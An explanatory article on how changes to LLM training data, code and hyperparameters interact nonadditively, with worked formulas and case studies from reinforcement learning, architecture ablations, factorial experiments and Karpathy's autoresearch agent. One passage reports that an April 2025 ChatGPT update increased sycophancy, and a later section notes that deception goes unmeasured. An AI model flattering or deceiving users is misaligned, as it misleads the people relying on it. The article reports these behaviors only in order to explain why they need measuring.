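# Nonadditive interactions among changes to training data, code and hyperparameters

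## What does it mean for two changes to interact?

Two changes to the way a large language model is trained interact when the result of making both differs from what you would expect from testing each one separately. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its training pipeline is the data, code, training stages, reward signals and settings used to produce it. Developers constantly revise their pipelines, and because training is expensive, they often test each revision separately and then combine the successful ones in a single run. Most of the theory of interactions is older than language models and comes from epidemiology, genetics and the statistics of experiments, where people have long had to ask whether two causes together do more than each does alone.

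### The pipeline and the changes made to it

Training starts with pretraining. The developer sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to random values and then adjusts them over a very large body of text so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The result is called a base model, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is generally not yet fit for a specific use. Next, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update to the parameters makes highly rated responses more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to align a model with human preferences and, according to *Modularized Reinforcement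 Learning on LLMs* (2026), to improve skills such as mathematics and the use of software tools.

A change is one identifiable modification to this pipeline that a developer can switch on or off. The baseline is the pipeline without the change, along with the model that pipeline produces. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training a small model named SmolLM3, has examples of the main kinds of change. The team changed the data by trying a pretraining mix with 25% computer code, saw scores on English benchmarks fall, and settled on 10%. It also changed the training code to fix a bug that gave the same random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator) to every processor holding a part of the model. After the fix, each processor had its own seed. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, is a hyperparameter (a setting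 that the developer chooses and the model does not learn). Hugging Face set it to 0.0005 in its small test configuration, and halving it would be a hyperparameter change.

Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, then combining what worked and measuring again, because the components of a pipeline "often interact in nonlinear ways". OpenAI likewise tests many small adjustments independently before combining them. The usual experiment is an add-one test, which compares the baseline with the baseline plus one change. A leave-one-out test compares the full combination with the same combination minus one change. When changes interact, the two tests measure different effects for the same change.

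### The interaction formula

Let f be whatever the developer measures, such as the percentage of prompts on which the model behaves badly. Two changes, A and B, give four possible pipelines and so four values of f. The effect of A alone is f(A) − f(neither), the effect of B alone is f(B) − f(neither), and the effect of both together is f(AB) − f(neither). Subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect and the interaction is left:

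f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) derives this expression for two exposures that may cause a disease. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, applies the same four terms to two components of a machine-learning model.

Suppose a model behaves badly on 1% of prompts at baseline, on 2% with either change alone, and on 12% with both. Each change alone adds 1 percentage point, so if the effects were additive, the rate with both would be 3%. The interaction is 12 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 9 percentage points.

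The terms can also be grouped as [f(AB) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(neither)], which is the leave-one-out effect of A minus its add-one effect. In the example, the effect of A is 1 point in the add-one test and 10 in the leave-one-out test. Both figures are correct, because they measure the effect of A in two different pipelines, one with B and one without. The same holds for B. Adding the leave-one-out effects doesn't give the joint effect either. They sum to 20 points here, while the true joint effect is 11, because each includes the whole interaction and so their sum counts it twice.

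With more than two changes the bookkeeping grows. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, set it out for genetic mutations, and the algebra is the same for any changes that are either on or off. For three changes the total effect is the sum of three single effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way term:

f(ABC) − f(none) = (A + B + C) + (AB + AC + BC) + ABC

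Each letter or group of letters on the right stands for the corresponding effect. The three-way term is how much the interaction of A and B changes when C is present. It can be large even when all the single and pairwise terms are zero. For example, if the rate stays at 1% under every single change and every pair but jumps to 10% under all three, the three-way term is 9 points, and a developer who tested only single changes and pairs would miss it.

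With n changes, there are 2ⁿ possible pipelines. Ten changes have 10 single effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 higher-order interactions, and measuring all of them takes 1,024 training runs. Researchers therefore run only some of the combinations and assume that most higher-order interactions are small. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) ran 16 of the 32 combinations of five changes to a small language model. Even with repeated runs, those 16 combinations cannot separate a pairwise interaction from the three-way interaction among the other three changes.

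The effect of a change also depends on the reference point. Poelwijk and colleagues distinguish effects relative to one baseline from effects averaged over many combinations, and the two can disagree. One of Sengupta's changes, an extra gate in the model's attention layers, reduced prediction error by 0.019 nats (the unit of the error measure) when added alone to the baseline. Averaged over the selected combinations, its effect was indistinguishable from zero. People who report "the effect" of a change usually mean its effect relative to one baseline.

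### Scale

Now suppose the rate is 1% at baseline, 3% with either change alone and 9% with both. If the effects added, the rate with both changes would be 5%, so the interaction on an additive scale is 4 percentage points. But each change alone triples the rate, and tripling 1% twice gives 9%, so the changes do not interact on a multiplicative scale, where independence means that the ratios multiply.

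The arithmetic behind this is short. If the baseline rate is p and the changes multiply it by a and b without interacting on the multiplicative scale, the four-term formula gives

pab − pa − pb + p = p(a − 1)(b − 1)

which is zero only if one of the changes does nothing. The converse also holds, as VanderWeele and Knol point out: if both causes have an effect and there is no interaction on one of these two scales, there must be one on the other. A bare statement that two changes interact therefore says very little until someone names the scale.

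An interaction can also be positive on an additive scale and negative on a multiplicative one. VanderWeele and Knol use data on lung cancer among people exposed to asbestos, to smoking, or to both. The risk from both exposures together is far higher than an additive model predicts and somewhat lower than a multiplicative model predicts.

| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Addition predicts | Multiplication predicts |
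|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 1% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Second example | 1% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Lung cancer (A asbestos, B smoking), from VanderWeele and Knol | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.95% | 4.50% | 1.51% | 5.79% |

The choice is easier for safety, because a limit on how often a system may cause harm is a limit on the rate itself, so the shortfall in percentage points is what matters. VanderWeele and Knol make the equivalent argument for public health, because the number of people an intervention helps depends on the difference in risk, and the same ratio can mean a much larger difference among people whose risk was already high. Over a million conversations, tripling the rate from 1% to 3% adds 20,000 bad responses, while tripling it from 3% to 9% adds 60,000. If the limit were 6%, each change in the second example would pass alone, and so would the 5% that addition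 predicts for the pair, but the model trained with both changes would fail at 9%.

A developer should still use ratios if they describe a pipeline better, and convert the predicted result to a rate before comparing it with the limit. Adding effects can also fail near the top of the range. If two changes each raise a rate from 10% to 60%, adding their effects gives a predicted rate of 110%, which is impossible.

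Some industries state their risk limits in absolute terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers more often set thresholds on a model's capabilities, as a proxy for risk, or compare its risk with a baseline.

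### Accumulation

When developers compare a model with a baseline, they can easily confuse accumulation with interaction. Twenty changes that each add a quarter of a percentage point will move a rate from 1% to 6%, even if every interaction term is zero. Adding up the individual effects predicts this total exactly, but developers can miss it if they never do the addition, or if the baseline moves along with the model so that each step looks small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" pattern when developers measure risk against shifting baselines.

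Developers commonly compare each new version of a model with the one before it, so the baseline shifts with every release. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that the result of an automated text-safety test, where lower is better, rose 1.17 percentage points from the previous version. The card for that version, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, reports a fall of 1.35 points from its own predecessor. If the test stayed the same, the two changes nearly cancel, which is reassuring. But a reader has to combine the cards to find that out, and the differences alone don't show how close the rate is to any limit.

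Accumulation is fairly easy to address by measuring every release against an old baseline, or by adding up the separate effects if the tests are precise enough. Adding up the separate effects misses an interaction, because the interaction term appears only in a run that contains both changes. Whether changes accumulate or interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Ten changes that each multiply a 1% rate by 1.3 bring it to almost 14%, while adding their separate effects predicts 4%. This is pure accumulation if effects are measured as ratios, but a large interaction if they are measured in percentage points.

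### Redundancy, reinforcement and reversal

Interactions take different forms, and they have very different consequences for someone who relies on separate tests.

Redundancy means that two changes together do less than the sum of their separate effects, often because both supply the same benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much computing power each of several improvements saved. Multiplying those savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so they were redundant on the multiplicative scale. When redundant changes each increase a harmful behavior, adding their separate effects overstates the danger.

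Reinforcement is the opposite case, in which the changes together do more than the sum. The jump from 2% to 12% is an example.

A reversal of sign occurs when a change moves the measurement one way on its own and the opposite way when combined with another change. Suppose the bad-behavior rate is 4% at baseline, 3% with either change and 8% with both. Each change looks like a safety improvement in its add-one test, but adding it when the other is already in place raises the rate from 3% to 8%. Geneticists have measured such reversals. In *Environment-dependent epistasis increases phenotypic diversity in gene regulatory networks*, Baier, Gauye and colleagues (2023) combined mutations in a small synthetic gene circuit in bacteria and compared the circuit's output with a multiplicative prediction. Of 3,900 measurements, 2,202 departed significantly from the prediction. In 1,230 of those, mutations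 that each raised the output on their own lowered it below the original level when combined. These results show that reversals need not be rare, though a bacterial circuit is no guide to how common they are in language models.

A reversal, where an effect goes up in one setting and down in another, also persists under any rescaling that preserves order, because no such rescaling turns a rise into a fall. Other interactions can depend on the scale. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) examined 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and inherited predisposition in human traits. About 23% of them disappeared when the researchers took the logarithm of the trait.

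### Three meanings of "harmless alone"

Accounts of combined changes often describe each change as harmless on its own. That phrase can mean three things, and what we can infer from a bad combination depends on which one is meant.

The change may really have no effect in the baseline. Hugging Face's seed bug is a nearly pure example. For a model that fits on one processor, the faulty line of code and the repaired one do the same thing, because there is only one seed to set. Splitting a model across processors was also harmless when each processor had its own seed, since the split and unsplit runs matched. The harm came entirely from the interaction, as performance dropped only when a split model used a shared seed. The drop was large enough that the team restarted a run it had already trained on a trillion tokens.

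More often, the change has an effect too small for the test to detect. If the developer in the first example tests each model on 1,000 prompts, the baseline misbehaves about 10 times and the model with change A about 20 times. That difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, so the developer could record a doubling of the bad-behavior rate as "no significant effect". Randomness in training adds to the uncertainty, since two runs of the same pipeline with different seeds produce different models. Sengupta's first estimate of that noise, made without repeat runs, was about six times too high and hid the real benefit of one of the five changes.

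It may also be that nobody measured the effect. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's model in April 2025, none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. A change can pass every evaluation of this kind and still greatly increase sycophancy by itself.

When an update built from individually approved changes goes wrong, that alone does not establish an interaction. If each change truly has no effect on its own, the problem has to come from an interaction. But if the tests missed the separate effects, twenty of them may have added up. And if nobody measured the affected behavior when approving the changes, a single change could be responsible for the whole problem. To establish an interaction, somebody has to measure the same behavior under each change separately, precisely enough to rule out the sum of the separate effects as the explanation.

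## Do improvements to a training recipe add up?

Researchers have taken the same measure of performance under separate changes and under combinations of them, so their experiments can detect interactions. When improvements are combined, the full recipe mostly beats the baseline by a wide margin. But the size of the combined gain often differs from what the separate tests predict, and a change that helps a great deal in one recipe can do almost nothing in another. Whether the combined gain looks larger or smaller than predicted is easy to misjudge, because it depends on which runs the researchers compared.

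### Adding one component or removing one

A clear case comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to work out which published techniques are worth using when a model learns to solve mathematics problems. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems it had not trained on, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the pass rate (the share of correct answers).

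Pass rates climb and then level off, so they fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, R(C) is the pass rate at that point and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, B sets how steeply it climbs, and K is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. A change can therefore help by raising the ceiling or by getting the model close to the same ceiling with less compute.

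The first experiments were add-one tests, each of which changed one technique in a baseline recipe and trained for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. One of these changes was a fix for numerical precision. During reinforcement learning, some processors generate the model's answers while others update its parameters. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule uses the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors matter. Having both groups do the output layer's arithmetic in 32-bit numbers reduces the mismatch, and in the add-one test it raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

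Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into one recipe, ScaleRL, and ran leave-one-out tests on it. In each test, they reverted one component to its baseline version and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. The precision fix no longer made much difference. Every variant's ceiling was within 0.02 of the full recipe's, which was the margin of error the researchers estimated by training the full recipe three times.

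If we treat everything else in ScaleRL as one change, we can use the interaction formula for two changes. The add-one effect of 32-bit precision is 0.09 and its leave-one-out effect is between −0.02 and 0.02, so the interaction is between about −0.07 and −0.11, which is a large redundancy. The baseline with only the precision fix had the same fitted ceiling, 0.61, as the entire recipe.

The likely reason involves the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates. Khatri and colleagues write that the precision fix brings large gains with the baseline's type of loss function because it reduces numerical instability. ScaleRL uses a different loss function, CISPO, which shows the same pattern as the precision fix. It raised the ceiling a lot in the add-one test, but going back to the old loss function within ScaleRL barely changed the ceiling. Perhaps either change is enough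 to reach the higher ceiling. The leave-one-out runs can't confirm this, since each run that lacks one of the changes still has the other. Testing it would require training ScaleRL with both changes reverted.

The two tests inform different decisions. The add-one test is relevant to a developer who runs the baseline recipe and is considering 32-bit precision, and its result supports adopting it. The leave-one-out test is relevant to a developer who is about to launch ScaleRL and is deciding whether to include 32-bit precision. Small leave-one-out effects don't justify dropping several components together. Each component looks dispensable while the others are in place, but removing all of them returns the developer to the baseline.

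Even the leave-one-out result depended on the model. Khatri and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model (one whose layers contain many sub-networks, of which only a few process any given token), and found that the recipe did better with 32-bit precision than without it. The interaction between the precision fix and the rest of the recipe therefore differed between models, which effectively makes it a three-way interaction. The researchers take this as a reason to keep components that look redundant, which seems sensible because a developer rarely trains only one model.

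Two problems with comparing the tests make the exact size of the interaction uncertain. The baseline becomes unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and the baseline with 32-bit precision after about 6,000, so the add-one ceiling of 0.61 is extrapolated, and the run might never have reached it. The margin of error also comes from the full recipe, which trains much more steadily than the baseline. But a fall from 0.09 to 0.02 or less is probably too big for these problems to explain.

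In the same runs, the improvements in ScaleRL hardly add up for the ceiling, add up somewhat for speed and, as far as anyone can tell, do add up for stability. Components that hardly affected the ceiling still affected the speed. With a common ceiling fitted to all the leave-one-out runs, the exponent B was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with the older loss function. Stability also improved, as the baseline with CISPO lasted for about 7,000 GPU-hours and the researchers ran the full recipe to 100,000.

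### Multiplying separate gains

Removing one component at a time can also make each component look more important than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches the same prediction error with half the computing power, its gain is 2. Estimates of AI progress have usually assumed that such gains multiply. Removing components one at a time overstated their gains in this paper, where the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured combined gain was 7.9.

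The models were tiny by current standards. The separate tests used a Transformer (the type of neural network behind today's language models) with 3.6 million parameters, and the researchers also trained Transformers of between 1.6 and 29 million parameters to see whether the gains changed with size. They started from a modern Transformer and reverted one part at a time to roughly what it was in 2017:

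| Part of the modern Transformer | Separate gain |
|---|---|
| Activation function | 1.17 |
| Position encoding | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalization layers | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | less than 1.05 |

The first four figures multiply to about 3.4, and the schedule brings the total close to the 3.55 that the researchers predicted. They then trained a "Retro" Transformer with all four components reverted at once (they count placement and type of normalization as one component). The modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro model.

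The larger pair of figures, a predicted gain of 21.7 and a measured gain of 7.9, compares the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. This pair adds less evidence than it seems to, because both figures include the same measured gain, about sixfold, from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. The researchers multiplied the separate gains by this sixfold gain to get the prediction. The prediction is therefore too high by a factor of about 2.7 in both comparisons, and the whole discrepancy comes from the four Transformer components.

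The combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains, which suggests that the changes reinforce each other overall, because the separate gains came from leave-one-out tests. In add-one tests, the same shortfall would indicate redundancy. For compute gains, the effects to add are the logarithms of the ratios. The sum of two leave-one-out effects includes their interaction twice, while the joint effect includes it once, so the sum is larger only if the interaction is positive. With four changes, the excess contains every pairwise interaction once, every three-way interaction twice and the four-way interaction three times. A positive excess shows that reinforcement outweighs redundancy overall, but it doesn't identify which interactions are responsible.

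The researchers' explanation fits this reading. They compare the modern Transformer to a modern car. A modern car with a Model T engine might run far worse than an original Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit that engine. If you judged the progress in engines by the damage from that swap, you would overestimate it, and the same goes for every other part. As a real example, they note that the Adam optimizer (a rule for updating parameters during training) makes Transformers more efficient to train, yet most of the best LSTMs used a different optimizer.

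The two studies found interactions of opposite sign. In ScaleRL, the precision fix mattered less when the rest of the modern recipe was present. In the small Transformers, the modern parts generally mattered more when the others were present. The summary "combined gains fall short of separate gains" would fit both results but hide this difference.

The strength of the reinforcement is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The 1.33 and the 7.9 come from curves that the researchers fitted across many model sizes. A footnote in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives results from individual training curves instead, in which the modern Transformer is 2.7 times as efficient as the Retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Multiplication predicted a gain of 3.55, which is 1.3 times the gain measured from individual curves and 2.7 times the gain from fitted curves.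 The individual-curve gain is arguably the fairer one to compare with 3.55, because the researchers did not run most of the individual components at several sizes, so the components' separate gains do not come from fitted curves either.

Whether any effect changed sign also depends on which of the two figures is used. Going back to the old placement of the normalization layers makes the modern Transformer 1.87 times less efficient. If reverting everything makes it only 1.33 times less efficient, then reverting the other parts must have recovered some of the loss, so in a network with the old placement, the newer parts would together be worse than the ones they replaced. If the total is 2.7, there is no sign of this.

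### Running the combinations

Add-one and leave-one-out tests skip most of the possible combinations of changes. They can show that a change interacts with the rest of the recipe, but rarely which part it interacts with. A factorial experiment tests combinations directly.

Sengupta did this in November 2026 with five changes to a model of about 51 million parameters, training on 300 million tokens of web text. The changes were:

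- expert layers, which turn the network into a mixture of experts
- Muon, an optimizer that replaces the usual AdamW for most of the parameters
- hybrid layers, where six of the eight attention layers give way to layers with a compact running memory of the text, a design called Gated DeltaNet
- extra normalization
- an attention gate, which Sengupta paid for by making other layers narrower, so that the number of parameters in use stayed about the same

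A full factorial experiment on the five changes would take 32 configurations. Sengupta used a fractional factorial design and ran only the 16 with one, three or all five changes on. Each change is on in eight of these and off in the other eight, and the four on/off combinations of any two changes appear equally often. The estimated average effect of Muon is the average loss of the eight configurations with it minus the average loss of the eight without it. The other changes are equally common in both groups, so their own average effects cancel.

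The advantage of a factorial design is that every run contributes to every estimate. Sengupta ran each configuration with two random seeds, for 32 runs in total, and found that repeat runs of the same configuration had a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats. An add-one test that compares two single runs would therefore have a standard error of about 0.005 nats, while the factorial estimates have a standard error of 0.0013 nats.

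The drawback is aliasing, which means that certain effects cannot be separated using the selected runs. Because the product of all five numbers is always +1, the product for the gate and Muon always equals the product for normalization, experts and hybrid layers. The comparison of runs that estimates the interaction of the gate with Muon is therefore also the one that estimates the three-way interaction of the other changes, and its result is the sum of the two effects. Each single effect is likewise mixed with a four-way interaction. To separate the mixed effects, Sengupta would have to run some of the other 16 configurations.

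Here are the average effects and the six pairwise interactions that exceed the noise margin of 0.0043 nats, which is adjusted for making 15 comparisons at once. Lower loss is better, so a negative interaction means that two changes do better together than adding their separate effects would predict.

| Change or pair | Effect on loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Expert layers | −0.0983 |
| Muon | −0.0506 |
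| Hybrid layers | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalization | −0.0194 |
| Attention gate | +0.0018 |
| Muon and hybrid layers | +0.0122 |
| Gate and Muon | +0.0116 |
| Extra normalization and expert layers | −0.0111 |
| Muon and expert layers | −0.0092 |
| Gate and expert layers | −0.0068 |
| Gate and extra normalization | −0.0052 |

Sengupta concludes that the gains "mostly combine", which is right for the large ones. The gain from expert layers is about eight times the largest interaction. The configuration with all five changes also had the lowest loss of the 16 with both seeds. But interactions matter a good deal for the smaller gains, such as the one from hybrid layers.

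An interaction in this table is half of what the interaction formula gives. It is the amount by which one change moves the effect of the other away from its average, up or down. If higher-order interactions are negligible, the effect of the hybrid layers is −0.0365 + 0.0122 = −0.0243 with Muon and −0.0365 − 0.0122 = −0.0487 without it. Their gain is about 0.049 nats in a pipeline that uses AdamW and 0.024 in one that uses Muon. The same calculation for Muon completes the picture, with losses relative to a model that has neither:

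| | Ordinary attention | Hybrid layers |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0 | −0.049 |
| Muon | −0.063 | −0.087 |

The separate gains add up to 0.112 nats, and the two changes together deliver 0.087, or 78% of that. The gains mostly add up, but the hybrid layers help only half as much with Muon as with AdamW. A developer who used a test on an AdamW baseline to decide whether such a large change to the network was worth the engineering would expect twice the gain that the layers provide with Muon.

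That split assumes that higher-order interactions are negligible, which one of Sengupta's measurements gives some reason to doubt. With the first seed, adding the gate alone gained 0.019 nats. If there were only pairwise interactions, the gate's effect when added alone would be its average effect minus its four pairwise interactions, which for that seed is 0.0021 − 0.0014 = +0.0007, or almost no effect. The measured result differs from this prediction by about 0.02 nats, nearly four standard errors if the runs are independent. Either some higher-order interactions are sizable or the single baseline run was unusually bad, and we cannot tell which from the runs Sengupta chose. Running a few more configurations could therefore change the estimates of 0.049 and 0.024 for the hybrid layers.

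Some of the changes also alter more than one thing at once. The expert layers triple the model's total parameters, so their gain partly reflects a bigger model. Switching to Muon also changes the learning rate. Sengupta chose one learning rate for each optimizer without retuning it for each network, so part of an apparent interaction between Muon and the hybrid layers could come from a learning rate that suits one combination better than another.

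### Keeping changes one after another

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reported a result that looks much more favorable to the idea that improvements add up. He had let an AI agent experiment without supervision on nanochat, a small open-source project he maintains for training language models. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days in this setup, called autoresearch, and found 20 changes that improved training. According to Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026), Karpathy described the roughly 20 changes as additive. They included adjustments to the attention layers, the optimizer settings and the initial values of the parameters.

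Karpathy's own account is in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which tracks the time needed to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 benchmarks. The agent had worked on a model with a depth setting of 12, but Karpathy writes that the changes "easily translated" to a model of depth 24, where they cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Five repeat runs averaged a benchmark score of 0.2690, well above the 0.2565 they had to beat. Much of the saving came from training on about 8% less data, which the better recipe made possible. On the forum Hacker News, achierius and karpathy (2026) discuss a second round of changes, including some new pieces of network architecture, that cut the time to 1.65 hours.

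This does not conflict with the interactions in the other studies, because of how the agent chose its changes. Garry's List, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, quotes Karpathy's description of an agent "accumulating commits as it finds better settings". When a change improves the result, the agent keeps it, and the next experiment starts from there. If f₀ is the performance of the original recipe and f₂₀ the performance after 20 kept changes, then

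f₂₀ − f₀ = (f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f₂₀ − f₁₉)

The intermediate terms cancel, so this equation holds whatever the interactions are. Apart from noise, gains from a sequence like this always add up on the model where the agent measured them. A change that clashed with those already in place, or merely duplicated them, would have failed its test. The agent therefore selected the 20 surviving changes for working together, in the order it tried them.

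The gain credited to each change depends on the order in which a researcher tries them. With the figures for Muon and the hybrid layers, a researcher who tries Muon first would record a gain of 0.063 nats for Muon and another 0.024 for the hybrid layers. Starting with the hybrid layers would give 0.049 for them and then 0.038 for Muon. The total is 0.087 either way, but a researcher who kept only changes worth at least 0.03 would keep the hybrid layers only if they were tried first.

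The same caution applies to public contests in which people build on each other's records. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, calculates that successive records compound to a 31-fold speedup. The whole recipe did become that much faster, but the speedups from individual tricks might not multiply to 31 if someone tested each trick on the original code. AI agents seem well suited to combining tricks in this way. Prime Intellect, a company that had agents work on a version of the speedrun, found them very good at "stacking methods together" and poor at coming up with new ideas.

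The transfer to the deeper model is better evidence. The changes still worked together at depth 24, even though the agent never tested anything at that depth. However, this result only shows that the 20 changes help as a bundle. A few could be useless or slightly harmful at depth 24 without anyone noticing, as long as the others made up for it. Some could also have been lucky from the start, since keeping the winners of 700 slightly noisy tests means keeping a few flukes. The five repeat runs rule out luck for the bundle as a whole, but not for each change. Nanochat settings also don't always carry over from small models to large ones. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) tuned at depth 12 was too small at depth 26.

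Testing changes in sequence is slow because each experiment has to wait for the one before it. Kahn reports that Karpathy wants many agents to explore different improvements in parallel. But gains add up in sequential testing because each change is tested on top of the earlier ones, and parallel testing would give that up. If two agents start from the same recipe and each finds five improvements, nobody has tested the two sets together. Developers whose teams test changes independently before combining them, as OpenAI does, already face this problem.

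### Performance and behavior

All of these experiments measure performance. Sengupta measured prediction error, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the compute needed to reach a given prediction error. Khatri and colleagues mainly measured the pass rate on mathematics problems, and Karpathy measured the time needed to reach a benchmark score. None of them measured how often a model deceives its users or helps with something dangerous, and there are good reasons not to assume the results apply to those behaviors.

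Whether changes add up depends on the outcome measured as well as on the changes themselves. The same components affected ScaleRL's ceiling, speed and stability differently, though all three are aspects of performance on one kind of task. Khatri and colleagues also found that runs with small batches kept improving on held-out problems of the type they trained on, while their scores on other benchmarks stagnated early. If two measures of mathematical ability can diverge within one run, prediction error is a poor guide to how changes combine in their effect on honesty.

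Prediction error is also a poor measure of rare behaviors. Because it is averaged over millions of tokens of ordinary text, a behavior that appears on 1% of prompts could become ten times as common with hardly any effect on the average. A bug can also lower the loss. During development, Sengupta discovered that faulty code let the model use information from the token it was supposed to predict. Tests on narrower layers had missed the fault because it appeared only at a particular layer width. It made the loss so low that, judged by loss alone, it would have ranked as the best change in the experiment.

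Developers also try many changes and discard those that make the loss worse in the current recipe, so bad interactions on loss tend to disappear before anyone publishes the result. This process doesn't filter out bad interactions on behaviors that nobody measures. If an agent keeps 20 changes because each one lowered the loss, those changes work together on loss, but the agent's experiments don't show how they combine on anything else.

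## Do hyperparameters and data sources keep their effects in new settings?

Unlike a component such as an attention gate, which is either in the model or not, hyperparameters and data sources come in amounts, and the best amount may change when something else in the pipeline changes. The best learning rate, batch size and weight decay usually do change, although being somewhat off often does little harm. Data sources also interact, but adding up their separate effects still ranks different mixtures fairly well.

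### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

Weight decay is a hyperparameter that shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update. The AdamW optimizer changes a parameter θ as follows:

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ_old − ηu

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the direction of the update, which AdamW computes from the current and recent batches. The effect of weight decay depends on the learning rate, because the amount of shrinking is the product of η and λ. Doubling the learning rate without changing weight decay therefore doubles the shrinking.

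Batch size enters through the number of updates. Each update shrinks what earlier updates contributed, so the final parameters are a kind of weighted average of past updates, and the average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps. Training on D tokens with B tokens per batch takes D/B steps. The fraction of the run that the average covers is therefore

τ = B / (ηλD)

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best τ for a 610-million-parameter model stayed the same across batch sizes from 63 to 2,016 sequences. Rearranging the formula gives λ = B / (ηDτ), so if η and D are fixed, doubling the batch size B doubles the best weight decay λ.

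In the same experiment, the benefit of tuning weight decay depended on the batch size. With a batch of 252 sequences, the loss was 2.563 with either the tuned value or the standard value of 0.1. With 8,064 sequences, tuning reduced the loss from 2.923 to 2.891. A developer who tested only the smaller batch would wrongly conclude that weight decay isn't worth tuning.

The best weight decay also depends on the amount of training data. Bergsma and colleagues found that the best τ falls roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens per parameter. Quadrupling the data for a model of fixed size therefore roughly halves the best weight decay. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also reports a lower best weight decay for longer training. With 20 tokens per parameter, its best values were between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model, well above the default of 0.1.

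Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle*, found that the interaction between learning rate and weight decay depends on the batch size. They trained a model with 164 million parameters at every combination of five learning rates and five weight decays. With batches of 512 sequences, the product of the two largely determined the final loss. One run had eight times the learning rate of another and an eighth of the weight decay, so their loss curves were almost the same. With batches of 8,192 sequences, the learning rate alone determined most of the loss.

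The number of updates seems to be the cause. At the larger batch size, 100 billion tokens take only about 12,500 updates. The small-batch runs also depended on the learning rate alone during their first 10,000 or so updates. When Li and colleagues started with small batches and switched to large ones partway through, the product mattered again.

Li and colleagues found that weight decay matters little at large batch sizes, whereas in *Power Lines* tuning it helped most at the largest batch. The ranges tested may explain part of this difference. Li and colleagues tested weight decay only up to 0.4, while the formula for τ suggests a best value several times higher, although the formula becomes less reliable at very large batch sizes.

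### Contradictory rules for the learning rate

Researchers disagree about whether to raise, lower or keep the same learning rate when training on more data. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice between raising and lowering it can depend on the batch size. The researchers trained models with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, using many combinations of learning rate and batch size. As data increases, the best learning rate falls if the batch size stays fixed, but rises if developers also retune the batch size.

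The effect of more data on the best learning rate depends on whether the batch size is retuned, as the exponents fitted by Ajroldi and colleagues show. For a typical model and batch size in their experiments, the best learning rate is proportional to D^−0.24 when the batch size B is fixed, where D is the amount of data. It is also proportional to B^0.80, and the best batch size is proportional to D^0.46. Retuning the batch size therefore adds 0.80 × 0.46 ≈ 0.37 to the exponent of D, for a total of about +0.13. When Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the joint optimum directly, they got +0.09. With ten times as much data, the best learning rate is thus about 40% lower if the batch size stays the same and, by the direct fit, about 20% higher if the batch size is retuned.

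Developers often lower the learning rate toward zero in the last part of a run. In these experiments, the best starting learning rate was up to four times higher when judged after that final phase than before it. Skipping the final phase in test runs saves a lot of compute, but it can lead a developer to pick the wrong learning rate.

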